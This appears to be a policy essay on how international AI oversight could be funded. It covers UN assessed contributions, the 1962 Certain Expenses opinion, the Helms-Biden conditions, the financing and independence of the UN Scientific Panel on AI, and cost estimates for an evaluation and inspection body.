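# Funding international AI oversight when the UN cannot levy taxes

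## What the UN can and cannot charge its members

International oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means work that governments hand to a shared body: assessing the risks of AI systems, setting standards for them, monitoring the companies that build them, or sending inspectors. Suppose governments hired an inspector to visit the data centres where companies train their largest models. Somebody would have to pay her salary every month, including the months she spent examining a company whose home government was the biggest contributor. A national government could pay her from taxes, but the United Nations (UN), an obvious employer for an international inspector, cannot tax anyone. It can bill its member governments, but it has little power over those that don't pay.

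### How the bill works

Article 17 of the UN Charter, the organisation's 1945 founding treaty, covers its finances and is reproduced in the United Nations' *About Finance and Budget*. The General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, approves the budget and divides the cost among members using a table of percentages called the scale of assessments. A Committee on Contributions advises on the scale, which is "broadly" based on capacity to pay, according to the United Nations' page *Committee on Contributions*.

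Each government receives a bill for its percentage, called its assessed contribution. Payment is due within 30 days, according to the US Congressional Research Service's *Global Taxation and the United Nations* (2002). Budget decisions need a two-thirds majority, so a government can vote against an item, lose, and still owe its share. Assessed contributions pay for most of the regular budget. The encyclopedia article *The United Nations Budget* contrasts the regular budget with "extrabudgetary" accounts, which hold money for particular programmes and which members may have no duty to fund.

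An assessed contribution is compulsory in law, like a tax, but only states owe it. The UN cannot bill an AI company, its shareholders or its customers, and each government decides how to raise the money it owes. If a government does not pay, no UN official can freeze its accounts or take its property.

The Charter sets only one penalty for arrears (overdue contributions). Under Article 19, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly once its arrears equal or exceed what it owed for the preceding two full years. The Assembly may still let the member vote if it accepts that the failure to pay was beyond the member's control. A government can stay twenty months behind indefinitely and keep its vote. A permanent member of the Security Council would also keep its veto whatever it owed, because Article 19 covers only the Assembly.

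In 1996 the General Accounting Office, which audits public spending for the US Congress, concluded that giving the UN the power to tax would require at least an amendment to its Charter. According to the Congressional Research Service, an amendment needs a two-thirds vote of the General Assembly and then ratification by two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The United States had already said it would block such an amendment. In July 1996 the UN's own Economic and Social Council recognised that the authority to levy taxes belongs to sovereign states.

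### The Court's opinion of 1962

Members seriously disputed how far their duty to pay extended when the Assembly charged them for two military operations. The UN had sent an Emergency Force to the Middle East in 1956 to supervise a ceasefire, and a second force to the Congo in 1960. Several members refused to pay, arguing that the Charter did not oblige them to fund such operations. In December 1961 the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal judicial organ, whether the costs were "expenses of the Organization" under Article 17. The Court ruled by nine votes to five that they were, in *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962).

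The judges began with the wording of Article 17, which refers to "the budget" and "the expenses" with no adjective. The Court declined to read "regular" or "administrative" into either phrase. The drafters had written "administrative budgets" a paragraph later, about the UN's specialised agencies, so they evidently knew how to draw the distinction. The Assembly's practice supported the same reading. It had put operational spending in the budget from the start, and the 1962 budget included $6.4 million for technical programmes in fields such as economic development and drug control.

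The objectors also argued that the Assembly could not charge members for peace and security because these were the Security Council's business. The International Court of Justice replied that the Council's responsibility is "primary", not exclusive, and that the Charter reserves only coercive action to the Council. Neither force had a mandate to fight a state. Once the Assembly apportions an expense, that decision itself obliges each member to pay its share.

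The Court held that spending counts as a UN expense if it serves one of the UN's purposes. Where an action appeared appropriate to such a purpose, the Court presumed it lawful. The purposes in Article 1 of the Charter include international peace and security as well as economic, social and humanitarian goals. Assessing the risks of AI would very likely fall within them.

Under the opinion, the Assembly may raise money through the ordinary scale, a special scale, voluntary contributions, or "some other method or combination of methods", so nothing in it would prevent a special scale for AI oversight that charged more to states with large AI industries, if two-thirds of the Assembly voted for it. The Assembly may also set up bodies to investigate, observe and supervise, but their use "depends on the consent of the State or States concerned". It could therefore charge every member for an AI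 inspector's salary and still be unable to get her into a data centre if the state concerned refused.

The opinion contains a loose precedent for the salary. In 1961, a UN working group had agreed without opposition that the regular budget should pay for investigations and observation missions meant to prevent possible aggression. The judges cited this as evidence of how members understood the budget. An agreement about aggression has limited relevance to AI, but it shows that members had accepted fact-finding as a shared cost.

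### Why some states still refused to pay

The opinion was advisory. The judges noted that the Charter's drafters had rejected proposals to give the Court final authority to interpret the Charter.

The USSR Government (1964) made the fullest case for refusing to pay, in a memorandum to the Security Council that September. It argued that the UN does not stand above its members, and that they can have a duty to pay only for action that complies with the Charter, which leaves decisions on armed force to the Security Council. In its view, neither operation complied, because the Assembly had created the Middle East force on its own authority and UN officials had run the Congo operation in ways that departed from the Charter. It concluded that members owed nothing for either, so there was no debt to which Article 19 could apply. It added that the Assembly itself had described the Congo costs as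 "essentially different in nature" from regular expenses. The Court had already dealt with that point, noting that the Assembly went on in the same resolution to apportion $100 million of those costs among the members.

The Court had the stronger argument on the wording of Article 17. The Soviet premise that unlawful action creates no debt was harder to answer, and the majority responded partly by presuming that the UN acts lawfully and partly by noting that no procedure exists for testing whether it does. France had proposed asking the Court directly whether the spending conformed to the Charter. The Assembly voted the proposal down, but the Court held that it was free to consider the matter anyway. Fitzmaurice agreed with the result but complained in *Separate Opinion of Judge Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice* that his colleagues in the majority had deliberately avoided some of the more general difficulties.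 In a dissent published with the opinion (International Court of Justice, 1962), the Soviet judge, Koretsky, accused the majority of playing down the military character of the Middle East force.

Time magazine traced the critical shortfall to deliberate refusals to pay for the two forces, and put ordinary arrears at only about $5 million. The Soviet share was $52.6 million. Nikita Khrushchev's successors told the Secretary-General that they would not contribute "a single kopeck", as JTA reported in *New Soviet Regime Refuses to Finance U.N. Forces in Gaza Area*. By 18 January 1965, sixteen states, including the Soviet Union and France, had passed the two-year limit on arrears, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1965), the record of the British Parliament.

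On a plain reading of Article 19, all sixteen should have lost their votes unless the Assembly excused them, and the United States threatened to insist on this. *Consensus and Authority Behind United Nations Peacekeeping Operations* (published online in 2009) describes the Assembly session that followed as "virtually deadlocked" over the money. According to Gorman (2023) in *Crisis in U.N. Financing Emerges Over Peacekeeping Expenses*, the members got past the deadlock by treating such costs as ad hoc and voluntary for a time. A great power did not pay despite a court opinion, a valid debt and a written penalty. If the Assembly voted to bill every member for AI inspectors over the objections of the United States or China, its legal position and its chance of collecting would both be about as strong as they were in 1962.

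### The American conditions of 1999

The United States supported enforcement in 1964. By the 1990s it was in arrears, and Congress used the debt as leverage. At the end of 1995 members owed the UN almost $2.3 billion. Two weeks later the Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, gave a lecture listing ways to supplement members' contributions, including a levy on fossil fuels, a charge on currency transactions and a stamp tax on international travel. He recommended none of them and left the decision to the members. But he told the BBC that such income would free the UN from the "daily financial will of the Member States", which was what his American critics feared. According to the Congressional Research Service, they objected that only sovereign states may tax their citizens and that a UN with its own income would be a step towards a world government.

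Congress responded with several laws. The best known is the United Nations Reform Act of 1999, usually called the Helms-Biden law after Senators Jesse Helms and Joseph Biden. Congress enacted it as part of the *Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2000*. Helms later told the Senate, according to the Congressional Record, that it had "justifiably used the leverage of the United States" by linking payment of arrears to reform.

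The law worked through certificates. Congress made money available for arrears in three instalments, for the fiscal years 1998, 1999 and 2000, and the Secretary of State could release each one only after certifying that the UN had met a list of conditions. Taxation was on the first list, and the later certificates could not go ahead if any condition on that list had lapsed. The Secretary had to certify:

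- that neither the UN nor its specialised or affiliated agencies had authority under US law to impose taxes or fees on US nationals;
- that none of them had imposed any;
- that none had, since 1 October 1996, officially approved a formal effort to develop, advocate or promote a proposal for such a tax or fee to raise revenue for itself.

The law's ban does not apply to fees for publications, or to other fees "not tantamount to a tax on United States citizens". It also exempts the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency that charges applicants for handling international patent and trademark filings, and staff assessment, the UN's internal deduction from its employees' pay. Many accounts leave out these exceptions. The Congressional Research Service, for example, omits the cross-reference to them when it quotes the ban.

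This matters for AI because a charge on developers could take different forms. If a company asked an international body to certify a model and paid the cost of the tests, the payment would look like a fee for a service. A compulsory percentage of the company's revenue would look like a tax, whatever it was called. A compulsory inspection at the company's expense would fall between the two, and Congress gave no definition of "tantamount" that would settle that case.

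Two other conditions on the same list prevented the UN from using a creditor's usual remedies for a cash shortage. The UN could not charge the United States interest on its arrears, and neither the UN nor its agencies could change their rules to allow outside borrowing.

The law's conditions governed only the release of particular arrears and did not forbid the United States to pay its ordinary dues. A separate provision, which Congress renewed every year from 1996 to at least 2002, barred voluntary contributions if the UN taxed Americans. After a 1999 report for the UN Development Programme suggested a tiny tax on internet data, Congress also forbade the UN to use American money to promulgate or enforce any rule authorising UN bodies "to tax any aspect of the Internet". It later extended the ban to currency transactions. The internet wording might well cover a UN charge on AI services sold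 online. The objection to UN taxation continued after the arrears that had prompted it, and in 2007 a senator introduced the *Protection against United Nations Taxation Act of 2007* to revive the certificate on taxation.

### Three legal homes for an AI body

The review *International AI Institutions* covers 49 proposals for new AI bodies and sorts them into seven models, from scientific panels to enforcement agencies. Its introduction lists five open design questions, about combined mandates, centralisation, formality, voting and keeping the mandate up to date. Funding is not one of them, although a body's legal form determines whom it can charge.

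The General Assembly can create a subsidiary organ by resolution under Article 22 of the Charter, and states need not ratify anything. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts took up their appointments in February 2026, was created this way. If the Assembly puts the organ's costs in the regular budget, every UN member owes a share, including those that voted against it. The Assembly can also leave the organ to rely on voluntary contributions. It cannot give the organ a right to enter a country or to charge a company. Those limits may be tolerable for the kind of body that Hausenloy and Dennis (2023) recommend in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*. They argue that the UN lacks the technical capacity to regulate advanced AI and should concentrate on building norms and consensus, which requires a secretariat and meetings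 more than inspectors.

A specialised agency, such as the World Health Organization, is a separate organisation with its own treaty, its own members and an agreement linking it to the UN. Its governing body bills its members under that treaty. The General Assembly approves the financial arrangements between the UN and the agency, but it examines the agency's administrative budget only to make recommendations. It cannot bill the UN membership at large for the agency's costs. However, the founding states can write provisions into the treaty that the Charter lacks, such as a duty to admit inspectors, a stiffer penalty for arrears or a schedule of fees for companies.

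States can also found a treaty organisation outside the UN, as they did in Shanghai in July 2026 with the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Its members can agree on any financial rules they like, and the General Assembly has no say in its budget. The Helms-Biden conditions mention only the UN and its "specialized or affiliated agencies", so they probably would not cover an organisation with no UN link. The policy behind them would still apply, since the State Department declared in July 1999 that the United States opposed global taxation by the UN "or any other international organization".

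Only the Assembly can charge a state that would rather not pay. An agency or an outside organisation may have much stronger powers, but a state that stays out of its treaty owes nothing and doesn't have to admit inspectors, and the members that did join must cover the share it would have paid. A few countries host most of the leading AI developers, so if one of them stayed out, an oversight body could lose both a large contributor and access to the companies most in need of inspection.

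### The four sources of money

Whatever its legal home, an oversight body can draw on four kinds of income: assessed contributions, voluntary contributions, fees and levies. Voluntary contributions are money that states, foundations or companies choose to give, often for a purpose the donor names. Fees are what users pay the body for its services. A levy is a charge on an activity or product, such as the fossil fuel levy on Boutros-Ghali's list. States collect levies under their own laws and pass the proceeds on, so they keep the power to tax.

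| Source | Who pays | Why they pay | What happens if they stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed contribution | Member states | A treaty obliges them | Arrears build up; at the UN, a state can lose its Assembly vote once it owes two years' worth |
| Voluntary contribution | States, foundations, companies | They choose to | The money ends, usually with no penalty |
| Fee | Users of a service, such as a company that wants a certificate | The service has a price | The body can withhold the service |
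| Levy | Companies or consumers, through their own government | National law compels them | The government can pursue the payer; the body can only press the government |

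## Who pays for the AI bodies that exist now

No international body inspects AI developers yet. The bodies that exist in October 2026 summarise research, hold meetings or bring national experts together, which requires officials' time, meeting rooms and plane tickets. At the UN, members decided that existing staff should do the work and invited donors to help fund the rest.

### What resolution 79/325 provides

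The UN General Assembly created two of the bodies on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) consists of 40 experts who summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They must give the Assembly one report a year and may add shorter thematic briefs, but they may not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) is a yearly meeting of up to two days, where governments, companies and other interested groups hear the Panel's report and discuss it. Neither body deals with military AI, and the resolution gives neither the power to test a model, demand a company's documents or enter a data centre.

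In paragraph 10, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to arrange secretariat support "within existing resources and mandates", drawing on the capacities of the whole UN system. It provided no new money for this new work. Members still pay for some of it, although they are not billed for it separately. If dues cover the salary of an official who spends half her week on the Panel, members pay for that half week of Panel work, and some other programme loses her time.

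In paragraph 11, the UN General Assembly encouraged states, "the private sector, financial institutions, foundations and other donors" to support both bodies through voluntary contributions, and it wanted those contributions made public. The paragraph does not exclude AI companies, so a company could help pay for the body that assesses the risks of its products, as long as the contribution was public.

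The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), a draft from mid-July, already contained both paragraphs almost word for word. In the following weeks, governments changed the rules on who would sit on the Panel, adding a limit of two members per nationality (the draft had limited only members with the same affiliation) and a promise of "due consideration" for government-nominated candidates. The draft was the fourth revision, so governments may have argued about money earlier, but by July they seem to have cared more about who would sit on the Panel.

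The Dialogue is cheap by design because it meets alongside conferences that the UN already holds. The first took place in Geneva in July 2026, next to a summit of the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU), and the next will be in New York in 2027. *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025), a comment from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, warned that the choice of those two cities could create financial, travel and visa barriers for delegates. The resolution leaves travel support for developing countries to donors. A donor that pays for some delegations and not others could affect who attends without changing the agenda.

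### Lent staff and unpaid experts

Secretary-General António Guterres presented his list of 40 experts to the press in February 2026. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the ITU and UNESCO would provide staff for the Panel's secretariat. Guterres's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, would coordinate them.

Sherwin Bryce-Pease, a South African broadcaster, then read paragraph 10 aloud and asked how a system with no money would support the Panel. According to the UN transcript of the press conference, Guterres said he was sure there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding", because the purpose was of global interest. He added that members would meet their obligation to pay their dues, and that he expected them to change the UN's financial rules so that it could carry on without major problems. Another reporter asked why he was confident that the United States would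 pay. He replied that "obligations are obligations" and that it was not a matter of confidence.

Most of this answer concerned the UN's general shortage of cash. Dues paid on time and better financial rules would help the UN meet its payroll, but they would not give the Panel a budget. Only the hope of finding funding somewhere was specific to the Panel, and under the resolution that funding had to come from donors.

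"Existing resources" were also shrinking. The Assembly approved a regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026, $270 million less than the year before, with almost 19% fewer staff posts, according to IISD's *UN’s USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*. The digital office may have avoided the deepest cuts, since a United Nations budget text for 2026 lists additional resources for the office. But the Assembly's budget advisers had already noted a "significant increase" proposed for one of its sections and asked for a fuller account of who did what, to avoid duplication. CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established* quotes their report and says the Assembly's budget committee followed their guidance.

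The UN pays the Panel's experts no salary. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* describes membership as "a non-remunerated position", with a term of three years. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the Panel's two co-chairs, told the Assembly on 19 June 2026 that most members attended two or three meetings a week while they drafted their first report. His remarks appear in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript that may contain errors.

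Members either work those hours in their free time or are released by their employers to do so. Four of the 40 hold their main jobs at big American technology firms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. If those firms let their employees do Panel work on company time, they subsidise the Panel in kind. It is doubtful whether such a subsidy counts as a "voluntary contribution" that must be published under paragraph 11. The resolution does limit each employer to two members.

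The Panel has a mandate from the whole UN membership, but it cannot meet in person without funding. Spain offered to host the first meeting, and the members met in Madrid in April 2026. Bengio, the scientist in charge of the Panel, credited that retreat with settling the structure of the report less than three months before the deadline. He then publicly asked governments to help pay for more, saying "It's necessary to continue funding such initiatives, please", according to UN Transcripts.

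### The argument over the secretariat

Competition for money also affected who ended up running the secretariat. Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries before he wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article. By his account, UN organisations with overlapping digital mandates compete for shrinking donor contributions. They fight over mandates, he writes, lobby governments to strengthen their own, and interpret the rules in their own favour.

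Oweke writes that governments therefore wanted the UN to handle only administration and logistics, and did not want to give the secretariat to the digital office. That is why paragraph 10 mentions the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which brings together UN organisations working on AI. The secretariat ended up with staff from three organisations, working under an envoy. Critics of the Panel still describe the secretariat as part of the digital office.

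Oweke took part in these negotiations, and his bloc wanted governments to have more say over the Panel's administration and the choice of experts than they got. His point about incentives is still plausible. An office that must raise money from donors has a reason to make its projects look attractive to them, and a prominent scientific panel appeals to donors.

### The vote of 117 to 2

Members had adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus. The United States did not call for a vote on it, although at the same meeting it called for one on an unrelated text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against that text, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

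By February 2026 the United States had hardened its position. When the General Assembly was appointing the Panel's 40 experts, the American representative asked for a recorded vote and called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to stick to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

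The Inquirer reported that the United States also refused to "cede authority over AI" to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the experts had not been chosen transparently. The objection about authority is hard to reconcile with the resolution, which gives the Panel no authority and lets it publish a report that any government may ignore.

The vote easily cleared the two-thirds majority that a budget decision needs, so the same countries could in principle have put the Panel in the regular budget and billed the United States for its share. I doubt enough of them would have agreed, because unlike appointing unpaid experts, adding a budget line would have cost every member money in a year of deep cuts.

 

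The United States owes nothing specifically for the Panel, though any UN dues it pays help cover the salaries of officials the digital office lends to the Panel. It can read the Panel's reports, as anyone can, and two Americans are members. Economists call enjoying a shared benefit while others bear the cost free riding, though the American government would presumably reply that it never wanted the benefit.

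### The donors and what they could influence

The preliminary report that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published in July ends with a page on donors and the secretariat. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, write in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. They found no amounts, conditions or split between cash and help in kind, so the list doesn't show whether Spain contributed the Madrid meeting, cash or both. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, so she is unlikely to be hostile to the idea.

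A list of donors' names without amounts seems to fall short of the resolution, in which members asked for contributions "that are made public in the interest of full transparency". A reader who cannot tell a gift of $10,000 from one of $10 million does not learn much about who supports the Panel. However, the text never mentions amounts, so a donor could argue that its name is enough.

In September 2025, before the Panel existed, Chatham House reported that the digital office would "apparently" depend on voluntary funding, including from technology companies, and that some experts feared for the new bodies' independence and ability to last. No AI company is among the four donors named in July. The closest is the Omidyar fund, which Tucker and colleagues describe as rooted in technology-sector wealth. That is some reassurance about the Panel, but the digital office may have other donors for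 its other work.

None of the four donors has a formal say over the text. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI claims full discretion over its report's content, and Bengio told the Assembly that each member could approve the final draft or record a disagreement. No single member could block it. All three donor governments have nationals on the Panel, but so do 34 other countries, so their membership is little evidence of donor influence.

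A donor's leverage comes from the prospect of further funding. The Panel owes its first full annual report in 2027 and wants to hold more retreats before then. If one of three donor governments declined to renew its funding, the members might have to meet by video. The experts would notice this risk even if no one made a threat. There is no evidence that this dependence has affected any part of the report, and Tucker and colleagues state explicitly that the gaps in disclosure are not evidence of capture.

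They propose that donors pay into a common pool, or one reserved for the Panel, so that no government's money is tied to a particular output. This would make it harder for a donor to sponsor a brief on its favourite subject. It would do much less to make funding reliable, because a pool with four contributors still shrinks when one leaves, and the Panel would still have to seek a replacement.

### Conflicts of interest

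On its face, the resolution is stricter about the Panel's members than about its funding. Candidates must disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must continue to do so after their appointment. But although gifts to the Panel must be public, the UN General Assembly did not require anyone to publish members' disclosures, including any shares they hold in AI companies. It also set no rule for what happens when a member has a conflict.

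Governments began raising concerns about conflicts of interest on the day the Panel was appointed. Ukraine abstained partly because of the expert Russia had nominated. Ukraine's representative said the expert had close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. In June the European Union asked how the Panel managed conflicts in practice, since many members had ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. Pakistan asked for safeguards because of large technology companies' role in AI research.

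Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate who is the other co-chair, answered that members had built in safeguards from the start, including continuing disclosure, confidentiality arrangements, limited roles for support staff and strict limits on access to meetings and documents. When members worried about undue influence, they raised it among themselves. According to UN Transcripts, she also admitted that members had felt pressure from governments and from the industry that funds much AI research.

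These may be good safeguards, but outsiders cannot check them. Confidentiality keeps lobbyists out of the drafting, but it also hides whether members with a stake in a question stepped aside. Tucker and colleagues found no declarations of individual interests in the report. They compare the Panel with three other bodies. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues recommend public declarations for the AI Panel, along with a committee and rules on when members must withdraw from a discussion.

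That recommendation seems right and would cost little to carry out. It might deter some candidates from industry, who know things about AI systems that academics do not. Losing them would probably harm the Panel less than a scandal about an undisclosed shareholding.

The Panel has to write such rules for itself. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member governments sets the procedures, including the conflict-of-interest policy. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, governments could not agree on detailed principles for the AI Panel and settled for a vague resolution. In February the United Kingdom urged the Panel's members to publish their operating procedures, and in June it asked whether they would publish their methodology.

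Even a panel with perfect disclosure and a generous budget would depend on research that others had paid for, because its mandate is to summarise existing work. Industry funds much of that research. Tucker and colleagues point out that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns about developers assessing their own systems, yet rests many of its claims about AI capabilities on evidence from developers or people close to them. The Panel itself calls the institutions needed for independent assessment "embryonic". A public body would have to pay for its own tests to escape this dependence. The Panel has no mandate to do so and, as far as anyone can tell, no money for it.

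Governments also have power over the Panel that does not depend on gifts. Under paragraph 12, when the Assembly reviews its wider agreement on digital technology, it may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. Chatham House expects that review in 2028, before the Panel members' terms end in February 2029. A Panel report that annoyed enough governments could therefore put both bodies at risk.

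### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, an older scientific report that Bengio also chaired, has a simpler arrangement. It reviews research on the risks of advanced AI. For its first edition, in 2024, the UK government provided a secretariat inside its own AI Safety Institute, a state body now called the AI Security Institute. Because one government supplied the staff, the report needed no scale of assessments or two-thirds vote.

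A host government in that position chooses the staff and can end the work by reassigning them. The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety* (2024) sets out principles of openness and transparency and allows experts to record dissenting views. Those rules protect the content from the host, but a change of government or a spending review could still threaten the report.

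In June 2026 the British delegate asked the Panel how it would avoid duplicating the Safety Report. The question was fair, although Britain had some interest in the answer. Two reports on overlapping subjects may compete for the same experts and donors. They also help readers check findings, because a finding that appears in both has passed through secretariats with different funders.

### National institutes and the Shanghai organisation

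Several governments have set up institutes to study or test advanced AI, which cooperate in what Canada's delegate called the International Network of AI Institutes at the UN Transcripts briefing. Each government pays for its own institute, so the network needs no shared budget for the technical work, and a state that leaves takes its own staff with it and owes the others nothing. But each institute answers to the government that funds it. Ministers can change its priorities or close it, and the other members have no vote. Membership also gives an institute no right to inspect a company in another country. Most states have little to contribute, since the Panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

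It is unclear who pays for the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which states founded in Shanghai in July. States signed the treaty in China, but that does not mean China covers the costs. The members may have agreed on compulsory dues, gifts or a subsidy from the host, and each would give the payer a different kind of influence. Dues would spread the cost and make it harder for one government to threaten the budget, whereas a subsidy from the host would leave the organisation about as dependent on one government as the Safety Report was on the British government in 2024.

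## What different kinds of AI oversight would cost

The Panel can operate with lent officials, unpaid experts and four donors because it only has to read and summarise research. A body that tested AI models itself would also need engineers and a lot of computing power. If it sent inspectors into data centres, it would need secure rooms for whatever they brought back. These tasks differ in cost by a factor of ten or more and must be paid for at different times.

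### Estimates borrowed from other fields

*A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) reviews the budgets of 20 international organisations to estimate what an AI body would cost each year. It sorts the organisations by function into six groups, following the AI researchers Maas and Villalobos. Annual budgets range from about $10 million for the IPCC to the $3 billion that member states spend on the International Space Station.

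| Task | Curl's yearly range | How AI might differ, according to Curl |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | $5–50 million | Reports need updating more often than climate reports, so experts would need pay |
| Political coordination | $50–500 million | Governments may refuse to hand over decisions |
| Enforcing standards | $50–500 million | Many more developers to check than there are states with nuclear weapons |
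| Crisis response | $100 million–$1 billion | Different harms need different specialists, so existing agencies should get some of the money |
| Joint research | $1–10 billion | Private companies bid up the price of chips and talent |
| Sharing benefits | $1–10 billion | Access to models may cost less than vaccines, but internet connections would cost a lot |

These are analogies rather than cost estimates, and Curl calls the existing budgets "imperfect proxies". An agency's budget is what its members agreed to pay, which may be more or less than the work requires. The IPCC is cheap partly because its scientists volunteer, and climate experts quoted by Curl call this arrangement "intense, stressful, and unsustainable".

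The bottom of the range for scientific assessment looks about right. If the UN paid the Panel's 40 experts for half their working time, at a full-time salary of $200,000, it would spend $4 million a year before support staff and travel.

Curl's range for joint research may be too high unless the project is meant to rival the big companies. He mentions a planned American programme to give researchers computing power, estimated to cost $2.6 billion over six years. This is about $430 million a year, less than half the bottom of his range. He also notes that research on AI risks often needs only enough computing to test and adjust existing models, which costs far less than training new ones.

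### What national institutes spend

National institutes already do some of the work that an international testing body would do, so their budgets are better evidence of its cost than the space station's. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before and after their release. It has a budget of £66 million per financial year (about $87 million at the exchange rate Curl used in 2024) and more than 100 technical staff, plus teams for policy, operations and strategy.

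Mint's opinion article *AI oversight* reports that the institute received £240 million from the government in 2025 as well as the yearly £66 million, so the larger sum presumably covers several years. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If that also covers several years, the annual budget will rise by much less than £120 million.

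The American counterpart receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In June a House of Representatives committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise funding for it, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if the bill passes, Congress would have to provide the money through a separate law.

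The British figure falls near the bottom of Curl's range for enforcing standards, but the institute does not enforce standards, and companies give it access to their models voluntarily. It also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, which an international body would have to rent or borrow. An inspectorate that tested models as thoroughly as the British institute would therefore probably cost more than $87 million a year.

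Monitoring AI from outside the companies would cost less. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) proposes an international body that would look for AI systems operating outside human control. It would rely mainly on public sources, such as shared chat transcripts and internet records, and would have no right to demand data from companies. The paper suggests a budget of about $50 million over the first two to three years, or roughly $17–25 million a year. This is another estimate by analogy, based on the size of comparable safety organisations, and by design it excludes the cost of responding to incidents.

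### What it costs to test a model

Evaluators usually test a model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. The expensive benchmarks now involve agents, AI systems that work through a task in many steps, such as reading files and running commands. Evaluators pay for every step, so a long task costs more than a single answer.

Running a model through a benchmark once is still cheap by government standards. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that testing one model cost several hundred dollars on a well-known set of software tasks, and that the most expensive of three models cost more than $2,200 on a harder set. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks. That is an average of less than $2 a run, or about $500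 to test one model on one benchmark.

Costs rise when evaluators repeat tests with different settings. A model's score depends partly on the software that lets it use tools, and evaluators may have to try several versions to find out what the model can do. Hugging Face describes a $22,000 comparison in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold between set-ups.

Evaluators also have to decide how long to let an agent work. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the usual limits changes which tasks agents can solve. A body that set low limits to save money could declare a model harmless when it had only run out of time. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* puts thorough and timely evaluation at "perhaps on the order of millions of dollars per year". The same capability then gets cheaper to run and reaches more people, so an overseer that waited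 for the price to fall would save money but lose the warning time before the capability spread.

Somebody also has to read the results. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that checking only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a huge mistake made along the way. Spending ten minutes on each of the leaderboard's 21,730 runs would take about 3,600 hours, or two working years. At $300,000 a year per person, including pensions and other employment costs, reading the runs would cost about $600,000, or 15 times as much as producing them. Reading just one run in ten would still cost more than producing them all. Software could do some of the reading, but people would have to check the software.

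### An illustrative budget for 150 staff

A hypothetical international body with 150 staff tests models and visits the companies that make them. It monitors ten developers, each of which releases two important models a year. The figures below for pay, buildings and travel are round-number assumptions, while the computing figure is based on the benchmark costs above.

| Item | Assumptions | Yearly cost | Total budget if this item doubled |
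|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 100 technical staff and inspectors at $300,000; 50 other staff at $150,000 | $37.5 million | $94.9 million |
| Computing | 20 models, 20 benchmarks each, 10 passes per benchmark, $2,000 per pass | $8.0 million | $65.4 million |
| Secure facilities | Offices, guarded test rooms and an isolated computer network | $10.0 million | $67.4 million |
| Travel | 4 visits to each developer, 6 people per visit, $8,000 per person | $1.9 million | $59.3 million |
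| **Total** | | **$57.4 million** | |

Salaries make up about two-thirds of the total, so doubling them has by far the largest effect. The assumed pay may be too low. Bollinger and colleagues warn that a monitoring body needs people who could earn what leading AI companies pay. Doubling pay for only the 100 technical staff and inspectors would raise the total to about $87 million.

Computing costs less than salaries but is much harder to predict. If evaluators let agents work ten times as long and the agents used all the extra time, the computing bill could reach $80 million and the total $129 million. Computing would overtake salaries at about five times its assumed cost. The body could cut this bill by accepting free computing from developers, but Bollinger and colleagues argue that an organisation that depends on a company's infrastructure cannot assess that company independently. Public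 computing from a host government would avoid dependence on developers but make the body dependent on the host.

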